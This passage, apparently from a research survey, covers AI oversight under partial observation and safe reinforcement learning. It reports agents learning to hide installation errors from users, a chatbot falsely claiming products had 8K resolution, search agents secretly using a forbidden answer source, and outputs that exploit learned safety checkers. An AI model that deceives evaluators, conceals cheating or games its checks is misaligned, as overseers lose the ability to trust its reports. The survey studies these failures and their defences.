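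She could prevent this by being more suspicious, but moderate suspicion isn't enough, because hiding is advantageous whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

In the second setting, the user is very suspicious. The CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the user is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure, and so values stopping at −4.4. RLHF selects the policy that attempts the installation with full logging, because the user can then see that nothing was hidden. This failure is called overjustification: the policy reduces E⁻, the user's expected underestimation of the return, from 5.4 to 0, but lowers the true return by 3.5.

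No intermediate level of suspicion would fix the second setting. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a better one. Lang and colleagues show that when CUDA's chance of working is above zero but below one in three, RLHF can't select the right policy, whatever the user believes.

In a companion example, silence in the log can mean success instead of failure. The agent may install NumPy, a Python library, which is worth 5 if it works and −1 if it fails. Failures always appear in the log, but successes appear only in a verbose mode, whose clutter subtracts 1 from the value. With even odds of success, a quiet installation is worth 2 more than not trying, and a verbose one is worth 1.5 more. Yet the agent never learns to install NumPy quietly. If the user gives more than a 30% probability that silence means success,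 the agent learns not to try, since it gets credit for the installation anyway. If she gives less than 30%, it learns to use verbose mode.

### Modelling what the human believes

J_obs equals J if the human knows the agent's exact policy, knows how the environment works, and updates her beliefs as an ideal Bayesian. A user who knew that the agent hides every error would be certain that a quiet log meant failure, and would value the hiding policy at 3, its true value. In general, she may still misjudge individual runs, but her errors average to zero. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic and point out that such a person could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return.

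A less demanding approach is to leave the human as she is and correct the algorithm. If the algorithm knows her belief B, it can treat each choice as one between expected returns under B and search for return functions that would explain her choices. By Theorem 5.2, the choices determine G up to a constant and up to any function G′ that some reward function on states generates and whose expected value under her belief is zero for everything she might observe. The paper calls the set of such functions the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the original guarantee holds again, this time for G.

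The user's choices leave the reward ambiguous in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she considers them equally likely, an algorithm could add 100 to the value of success with errors discarded and subtract 100 from the value of ordinary success, and the resulting reward would still fit every choice she makes. An agent trained on that reward would hide errors even though the algorithm's model of her was perfect.

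Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on the two examples, using a simulated human whose choices follow their formula exactly. They fitted a reward to each state from all 28 pairs of runs, computed the best policy for that reward, and repeated the training ten times in each of four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. The version that knew the human's belief found the optimal policy in three, but still hid errors in the fourth. One of its three successes was also in the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. Because the human was simulated from the theory, these runs check the calculations but provide no evidence about people.

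Knowing what the human believes can make the result worse. The paper describes a choice between three actions, two of which look alike and are equally bad. Ordinary RLHF values all three correctly. An algorithm with a perfect model of the human can't distinguish the two bad actions, and it may choose a reward function that values one of them far above the good action. To be safe, it would need another rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the feedback, and finding one is an open problem.

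It also needs B itself, a probability for every possible run given every possible observation, for each person who gives feedback. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief differs from the real one by a sufficiently small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ multiplied by a constant that depends on B and on the size of the returns. The constant can be very large when the human's observations barely distinguish runs of different value.

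Nobody holds beliefs about every line of every file an agent has touched, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a human who thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The example comes from an early RLHF experiment in which evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball. An algorithm supplied with the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

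The ambiguity disappears in this version if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across all observations to separate the features that matter. Suppose that in every video she believes either that the hand is near the ball and has grasped it, or that neither is true. Her feedback then reveals only the combined value of the two features. One video in which she can see the hand near the ball without a grasp would separate them.

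Lang and Forré also relax the demand for an exact model. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and itself leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but the proposal is preliminary and untested. This approach replaces the problem of writing down a person's beliefs with that of showing that some model is broad enough to contain them, and no theorem here gives a way to check that for a real evaluator.

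### Language models whose evaluators see part of the work

The alternative is to let the evaluators see more. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot can read a table of product features, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, but the customer can't. She has a requirement, asks questions, and decides whether to buy. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement. If it does, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

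The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had learned more about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

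They then recruited 200 people to use the two versions. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and these choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
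| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who collects ratings at the end of the conversation sees only the first row, which slightly favours the worse chatbot. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility. The comparison is strong because both versions learned the same task from the same kind of judge and differed in what the judge knew. The result fits deceptive inflation only loosely, because the definition requires the worse policy to look better, and a difference of 0.05 is negligible when individual ratings vary by about a point. The steady rise in satisfaction during training is better evidence that this condition holds. Because the training judge was a language model, the study does not show how far people's own feedback would have pushed the chatbot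 in the same direction.

An evaluator can miss more when an agent uses tools. Li and colleagues trained three small open models to answer questions by searching, with a reward that depended on the final result. The models also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. They used it in 0.1% to 0.9% of cases before training and in 99.7% to 100% afterwards. The share of cases in which a model used the source and presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search rose from at most 0.1% to between 5.2% and 14.6%.

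The researchers deliberately gave the agent a way to cheat and did not penalize it for cheating. Near-universal cheating is therefore expected, since the reward did not depend on how the agent found an answer. The concealment is more surprising, though most of the cheating was not concealed. Training on visible results also did not always increase deception. In a separate role-playing test, where the agent could admit or cover up a hidden mistake or motive, the same kind of training raised the deception rate slightly in one model, lowered it slightly in another, and cut it from 69% to 31% in the largest.

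## Expected cost in place of what happens

An overseer who sees everything can still approve a dangerous policy if she judges it by its average result. J, the true value of a policy in the RLHF theorems, is an expectation over runs, so a policy that does excellent work in most runs can score well despite doing serious damage in a few. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually respond by scoring harm separately from reward and limiting it, but in most cases they limit the expected harm.

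### Three ways to limit harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds two things to an MDP: a cost, which is a number of zero or more that scores the harm done at each step, and a budget d. Let C be the total cost of a run. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[C] ≤ d.

The expectation averages over everything that varies between runs, including the starting state, any random choices in the policy and the environment's responses. It uses the true environment's probabilities, whereas some alignment theorems use the agent's own beliefs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the expected-cost constraint as one of the field's most popular formulations. The survey also includes Safe RLHF, which tries to keep a language model helpful while preventing harmful answers,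 as part of the field.

Two stricter requirements concern the cost of individual runs. A *chance constraint* requires P(C > d) ≤ δ, so that at most a fraction δ of runs exceed the budget. An *almost-sure constraint* requires P(C ≤ d) = 1.

Suppose a policy costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so it meets an expected budget of 1. It also just meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.001, but fails one with δ = 0.0001 and fails the almost-sure constraint. A policy that costs exactly 1 in every run has the same expected cost, so the constraint E[C] ≤ 1 does not distinguish between them. That is reasonable if the cost is electricity, since somebody pays the total bill over many runs, but much less reasonable if the cost is injury.

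*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the two kinds of policy also earn the same reward. An agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same place, while going right ends the run. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in about 33% of runs, or (5/6)^6, and more than 20 units in about 2%.

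### Why the average is easier to optimize

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The expected cost is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the cost of that action in that state, and the expected reward is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that writing both this way turns a CMDP with known transitions into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

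A chance constraint depends on which costs occur in the same run, which the occupancy measure doesn't record. That is why the two factories with unreliable door sensors had the same expected number of wrong moves but very different chances of making at least one. Lu and Yi add that the set of policies satisfying a chance constraint is generally nonconvex, so a search can get stuck at a policy that is best only among nearby policies.

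The expected form also suits ordinary learning algorithms. Wachi and colleagues note that the value of the reward plus a multiple of the cost equals the value of the reward plus that multiple of the cost's value. A developer can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward, train as usual, and raise λ whenever the average cost is over budget. This is the *Lagrangian* method. Most such algorithms improve a policy by following gradients. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) suggest that researchers preferred cumulative costs partly because nobody had a usable formula for the gradient of a safety probability before their own earlier work supplied one.

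An almost-sure constraint requires a policy with memory. In the left-or-right example, the agent is always in the same state when it chooses, so a policy based only on the current state can't make it go left exactly five times. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state and prove that a policy based on this expanded state can do as well as one based on the whole history.

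These advantages of the expected form depend on letting the policy randomize. According to *Vulcan* (2018), the time needed to find a randomized policy for a CMDP grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under expected, chance and almost-sure constraints, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Randomizing can also hide harm, since a policy that chooses a harmless plan nine times in ten and a plan costing 10 the rest of the time meets an expected budget of 1. If the agent must stay within budget at every moment, even finding a policy that is approximately optimal in any useful sense is NP-hard in general, as McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

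### What a limit on the average implies

A limit on the expected cost does restrict individual runs, though only weakly. Choose any threshold a above zero. Runs that cost at least a contribute at least a × P(C ≥ a) to the expected cost, and the remaining runs contribute zero or more. Hence E[C] ≥ a × P(C ≥ a), and dividing by a gives *Markov's inequality*:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

If the expected cost is within the budget d, the cost reaches ten times the budget in at most a tenth of runs, and a thousand times the budget in at most one run in a thousand. The policy that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 reaches the second limit exactly, so no better bound can hold for every policy. When a = d, the inequality is *vacuous*, meaning true but excluding nothing, because it only limits a probability to at most 1.

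The same inequality turns a constraint on expected cost into a chance constraint. If the expected cost is at most δ × d, the chance of exceeding d is at most δ. A developer who wants to stay within a budget of 25 in at least 99% of runs can require an average cost of at most 0.25. The argument requires costs that are never negative, because otherwise negative costs in some runs could offset high costs in others.

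Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far the average and the worst runs differ in practice. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with an expected budget of 25, ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, and calculated the average cost of the ten worst. All five algorithms ran on a task called PointGoal1:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
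|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the budget on average, and its worst episodes had costs more than five times the budget. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for nearly three-quarters of its total cost. The other four policies exceeded the budget on average, as did every policy on the two harder tasks. Most of these results therefore show algorithms failing to satisfy the expected-cost constraint. Only the CPO result shows the constraint holding while the worst episodes go far over budget.

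Tightening the constraint didn't help on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, including some that penalize the worst episodes directly, and the return fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of about 130 or more. On two simulated locomotion tasks, though, just training a Lagrangian method with a lower budget brought the worst tenth within the original budget and kept the return high. They suggest that the outcome depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. The Markov conversion is always valid, but in some environments the only policies that satisfy the lower budget may hardly do the task.

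A chance constraint limits how often runs break a rule, but the agent can still break it as often as the limit allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate the constraint in some runs because doing so lowers their running cost. In one simulated environment, the average running cost was 0.96 for runs that broke the constraint and 16.38 for runs that kept it. The paper's remedy is to optimize performance only over the runs that satisfy the constraint, so that breaking it no longer improves the controller's score.

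### When the cost counts unsafe steps

In one common case, replacing the chance of harm with an expected cost is harmless. Let the cost be 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step, so that the total is the number of unsafe steps, N. A run contains an unsafe step exactly when N is at least 1, and Markov's inequality with a = 1 gives

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[N].

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the chance of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. Wachi and colleagues prove this by adding up the probabilities of an unsafe state at each step. The sum can overstate the chance of reaching any unsafe state but can't understate it. The expected count is therefore a *conservative substitution*, meaning that it can err only towards caution.

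A limit on the expected number of failures can be very cautious. In the factory whose sensor is dead all day with probability 1%, the chance of any wrong move is 1%, but the expected number of wrong moves is 1, which is 100 times a limit of 0.01. The extra caution disappears if the first failure ends the run, because the number of failures is then either 0 or 1 and its expectation equals the probability of failure. *Vulcan* assumes that failures are terminal, so it can treat a chance-constrained problem as an ordinary CMDP.

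Chen and colleagues bounded how much reward the caution can sacrifice. For a run with T + 1 steps, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ requires the expected share of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). This strict constraint is enough to make the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Any policy that achieves that probability also satisfies a looser constraint, that the expected share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ. The best policy under the chance constraint therefore earns at least as much reward as the best one under the strict constraint, and no more than the best one under the loose constraint. The gap between these two bounds is at most λ × δ × T/(T + 1), where λ measures the reward gained per unit of relaxation in the strict constraint, so the loss is small when safety is easy to achieve. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any policy, which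 is only approximately true of a neural network.

### A humanoid robot and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation with a cost of this kind, then ran them on a physical humanoid robot and a drone. They wanted the robot to stay in a safe set of states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Constraining that probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because an episode counts as safe or unsafe as a whole, which gives the algorithm little information about which step to change.

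They therefore gave each unsafe state a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and required the expected total to be zero or less. Over T + 1 steps, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the requirement is equivalent to keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. Some of these costs are negative, but adding δ to the total gives the number of unsafe steps, which is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies. In practice they also subtracted less from the cost of safe states near the edge of the safe set, which encourages the robot to keep its distance from the edge and can only make the constraint stricter.

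The proof holds as described if all steps count equally. But training worked better when the algorithm discounted later steps, and an unsafe step late in the episode then adds very little to the total. Mestres and colleagues prove that the chance of leaving the safe set is at most δ × κ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the steps t of an episode. They note that κ approaches 1 as γ does, but their experiments used γ = 0.99. The humanoid's ten-second episodes have about 500 steps, which makes κ about 30. With δ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure is then about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it is over 100. Both bounds are vacuous, since a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ, as the paper suggests, restores the bound of δ but makes the constraint about thirty times stricter for the humanoid.

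The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In simulation, the researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl within limits, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting. They recorded the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is what matters to someone standing next to the robot. Their method had substantially fewer violations than PPO, a standard algorithm without a safety constraint, and earned comparable reward on the walking task. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it performed better than CPO and very similarly to PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but nobody knows that weight in advance. The policies also worked on the real humanoid and on a small Crazyflie drone, which avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside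 its arena.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions, such as the required number of sample runs, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The algorithm also estimates the constraint from segments of 24 or 32 steps instead of whole episodes. If those segments come from all parts of an episode, late failures influence training more than they do in the theorem, which may partly explain why the robots did better than the bound. The evidence for the robots' safety is the measured violation rate, which covers only the tasks and conditions the researchers tried.

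### Confidence in the learning and risk in a run

In the humanoid paper, Mestres and colleagues prove that over K training updates, with probability at least 1 − K × δ̄, the expected cost never exceeds its limit by more than a stated margin. Readers can easily confuse δ̄, the chance that one update's sample runs mislead the algorithm, with δ, the allowed chance that the robot leaves the safe set during an episode. Collecting more data can reduce δ̄, but it doesn't make a given policy any less likely to fail.

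Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly distinguish expected cost from the cost of a single run. Their algorithm draws many candidate models of how a system moves, and uses a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true expected cost stays within the full budget d in every training episode and for the final policy. The parameter δ describes the randomness of learning and of drawing the models. In an appendix they stress that the constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". With δ = 0.01, a developer can be 98% confident that the average cost is acceptable, but that confidence doesn't extend to the cost of the next run. The policy that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 would pass with a budget of 1.

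Lu and Yi state both probabilities in one theorem. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the data, their algorithm returns a policy that exceeds its budget in at most a fraction δ of runs. To calculate that fraction, they track the remaining budget through each run, rounding the budget down and every charge up so that rounding can only overstate the fraction. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm returns "unresolved". They also show that the algorithm needs close to the minimum possible amount of data when each action has only a few possible outcomes. They assume that a planner can solve the remaining optimization problem, but don't claim that it can do so quickly.

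With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, the chance that a run exceeds its budget is at most 0.05 + 0.0001, or about 5%, averaged over both the learning and the run. Nearly all of that 5% covers the chance that training fails, which would affect every later run because they all use the same policy. If training succeeds, at most one run in 10,000 exceeds the budget on average. If it fails, the theorem places no limit on how often those runs exceed the budget.

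Even a successful policy will cause harm if enough people use it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per run gives 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 expected failures in a million runs, whether or not the runs are independent. If they are independent, the chance of no failures is about e^(−100), which is effectively zero. If a common cause makes runs fail together, there may be many days without a failure and then one with thousands. To ensure at least a 99% chance of no failures in a million runs, without assuming anything about how failures depend on each other, a developer would need a risk per run of at most 1 in 100 million.

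### Coverage on average and for each input

The same problem occurs in *conformal prediction*, which Scarbro and colleagues use in their shield for an aircraft that estimates its position from camera images. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability (the *coverage*), such as 90%.

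The method needs a score for how badly an answer fits an input, and a sample of inputs with known answers. Suppose the sample contains 99 inputs. The developer scores each true answer and takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new input comes from the same source as the sample, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the prediction set contains the true answer. This holds however poor the underlying predictor is.

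That 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of the aircraft's images show the runway in daylight and 10% show it at dusk. If the prediction sets contain the true position for 99% of the daylight images and 9% of the dusk images, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%. The guarantee holds, even though the sets miss the aircraft's true position for 91% of the dusk images. Similarly, a learned component with a low average error can still be unsafe when safety depends on its largest errors.

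The 90% also averages over the samples the developer might have drawn, so it combines confidence in the calibration with the risk for a new input. For a particular sample of 99, the coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. More data narrows that range but doesn't close the gap between daylight and dusk. A developer who knows about the gap can calibrate separately for each condition, which gives 90% coverage within each. However, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, because the sample almost never contains the same input twice.

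## An estimated world in place of the real one: Bayesian bounds on harm

A developer can run a robot in simulation thousands of times and count the accidents. But when an action might do irreversible damage, the developer has to estimate the probability of harm from a model of the world, which may be wrong. One response is to require safety in every plausible model, as Vignola and colleagues did with their sampled models of a moving system. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to machine learning in general. They asked whether a learner that doesn't know how the world works can compute an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm.

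A *theory* assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every action in every situation. One theory, τ*, is true and generated the data. The learner starts with a prior probability P₀ for each theory. After t observations, the theory's *posterior* probability P_t is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to those observations. A guardrail would check each action an agent proposes and block it if the upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. Researchers in the guaranteed safe AI programme call such a component a verifier.

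The paper introduces the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is about 6%, which is about a tenth of the true chance if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct member's estimate is among those considered. But always using the highest estimate would let one member with an implausible theory veto everything, so the learner also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

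### Independent data

The simplest results assume the observations are independent draws from one distribution. If the learner considers a finite or countable list of distinct theories and gives τ* a prior above zero, its posterior on τ* approaches 1 with probability 1. This property is called *posterior consistency*, and its proof relies on a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949.

From some point on, then, τ* has a higher posterior than any rival. The guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. That product is at least as large as the one for τ*, and the theory's posterior is no larger than that of τ*, so its probability of harm must be at least as large. That probability is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

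The theorem proves that this point exists but doesn't locate it. A learner's strong preference for one theory doesn't by itself show that the theory is true, because an early run of data may have been misleading. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence rates are available under further assumptions about the prior and the theories.

The positive prior on τ* is the realizability condition that Russell's defence of assistance games also needed. The paper uses a fair coin to show what can happen without it. The learner considers only two theories, for example that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. A surplus of ten heads over tails makes the first theory (7/3)^10, or about 4,800, times as probable as the second. A thousand tosses of a fair coin often produce a larger surplus of heads or tails. However much data the learner gets, it keeps swinging between near-certainty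 in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

If τ* is missing from the list, the consistency result can still apply to the theories closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how much worse they predict the data on average than τ* does. This does little to establish safety, because the closest theory may still be badly wrong about rare accidents, as was the driving model that scored better overall but did far worse in rare hazards.

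### Dependent data and the weak bound

An agent that learns while acting doesn't receive independent data, since its choices affect what it observes next. Its posterior on τ* may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall close to 0, which is enough for a bound on harm.

A new observation z multiplies the posterior on τ* by τ*(z)/m(z). Here τ*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave z, and m(z) is the average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The observation therefore multiplies 1/P_t(τ*) by m(z)/τ*(z). Because τ* generates z, the expected value of that factor is

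sum over possible z of τ*(z) × m(z)/τ*(z) = sum over possible z of m(z) ≤ 1.

So 1/P_t(τ*) never rises in expectation. Jean Ville's inequality, from 1939, extends Markov's inequality to quantities of this kind: the chance that such a quantity *ever* reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Taking k = 1/δ gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on τ* never falls below δ × P₀(τ*). When that holds,

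harm(τ*) ≤ P_t(τ*) × harm(τ*) / (δ × P₀(τ*)) ≤ max over τ of P_t(τ) × harm(τ) / (δ × P₀(τ*)),

where harm(τ) is the probability of harm under theory τ. The first step uses the lower limit on the posterior, and the second holds because τ* is one of the theories. This is the paper's "weak harm probability bound". With enough computing power, a learner could calculate everything on the right except P₀(τ*). It can't look that up without knowing which theory is true, so the developer has to assume a lower limit for it.

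Suppose δ = 0.01 and the true theory has a prior of one in a million, so the denominator is 10⁻⁸. The bound on the probability of harm is then below 1% only if every theory's posterior, multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts, is below 10⁻¹⁰. A theory that predicts harm with certainty and has a posterior of one in a billion gives a bound of 10%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

Even when the posterior on the true theory τ* is close to 1, the bound is at least about 100 million times the true probability of harm. An action with a true risk of one in a million gets a bound of about 100, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

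One in a million is also a high prior. A common rule halves a theory's prior for each extra bit in its shortest description, so a theory with a prior of one in a million is about 20 bits long. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, less than a short paragraph of text, has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

### Keeping only the credible theories

A stronger bound in the same paper avoids dividing by such a small number. The learner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is below δ × P₀(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner keeps τ* at every step. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

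In the example, α has to be just below 10⁻⁸. The theory with a posterior of one in a billion is then excluded once more probable theories hold nearly all the probability, and if only τ* remains, the bound equals the true risk. But any theory with a posterior of one in ten million can still block an action by itself. If the leading theory has a posterior of one half, up to about 70 million theories can remain. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior itself.

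They also show that no general argument can improve much on the factor δ. Suppose a rival theory gives a 100% chance that the first observation will be 1, while τ* gives it a 1% chance, and the two agree about everything afterwards. One time in a hundred, the first observation is 1 and the odds of τ* against the rival fall a hundredfold, which no later data can reverse.

### A bandit that explodes

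The paper tests these guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The agent has ten options, each with some of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an option's average reward is the number of paying features it has. If the reward on any step exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The setup is meant to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent begins by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so the true list is always among its theories.

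The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. They compared the guardrails based on the theorems with one that uses the posterior average and one that uses the true probability of harm, which would be unknown in practice. With α near 0, the guardrail based on the stronger bound rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior-average guardrail, which lacks the theorems' guarantee.

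The theorem guarantees that the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − 1,024α here, which is above zero only when α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm, and its good overall success rate came from less dangerous actions. The aircraft's prediction sets had the same weakness when good coverage in daylight made up for poor coverage at dusk.

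Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, because the risk accumulates over 25 steps, as it did under the shields' per-step limits.

### Approximate posteriors and the definition of harm

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, several of which concern computation. Computing exact posteriors over rich theories is intractable, so they suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and using similar methods to search for the cautious theory. They also propose working with partial theories, as people do when they imagine what could go wrong. But the proofs assume exact posteriors, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

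*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) formally defines that last problem. Safety hacking occurs when an output passes a learned safety check but violates the true constraint. A system that generates many candidate outputs and picks the highest-reward one that passes may be selecting for the checker's mistakes.

Approximate guardrails can also interfere with useful work. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents that used a learned model to predict the effects of their actions. Constraining one agent by these predictions raised its safety score by 5.8 percentage points but lowered its task completion by 4.7. Another agent followed safety requirements less often when it was told the predictions but not constrained by them. These agents had no Bayesian bound, so the results don't test the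 theorem, but they show that predicting harm doesn't always make an agent's actions safer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to limit excessive caution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) considers an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky, and proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. The proof uses a universal Bayesian prior and leaves computable approximations to future work.

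Defining harm is another difficulty. The theorems represent harm as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and they assume that the theories give it the right meaning. Suppose two theories differ only in that the variable means "harm occurred" in one and "the system recorded harm" in the other. While the recorder works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities do not change. If the recorder fails, the data will tend to favour the wrong theory, because the recorder produces the data.

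Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If α is small enough, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories for as long as the recorder works. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It must do so for this protection to work, because the data may not reveal the failure afterwards.

### From a trained predictor to the true world

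*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the neural network that would stand in for the posterior. The paper presents a safety argument for Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarized the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The core of the design is a Predictor, Q, that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write rather than simply imitate it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

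The argument involves three probability distributions. Q is the trained network's output, P_n is the exact posterior given the chosen prior and the n records in the dataset, and P* is the true distribution. Training aims to bring Q closer to P_n, and more computation should help. Bringing P_n closer to P* requires informative data and a prior that covers a correct model. The paper defends the second requirement, called realizability, by pointing out that its models can be programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific theory. Even with unlimited data, P_n may remain uncertain about things that nobody observes, such as a person's intentions.

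The 2024 theorems relate an exact posterior to the truth, while the 2026 theorem concerns how training might produce a Q that differs dangerously from P_n.

A guardrail again controls what the system releases, withholding an answer if Q predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm H by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so an increase of 1 raises a risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 370. A Predictor is *dangerous* if its whole deployment behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, as calculated with P_n, by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

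### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. Sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from P_n. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. Let C_bad be a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

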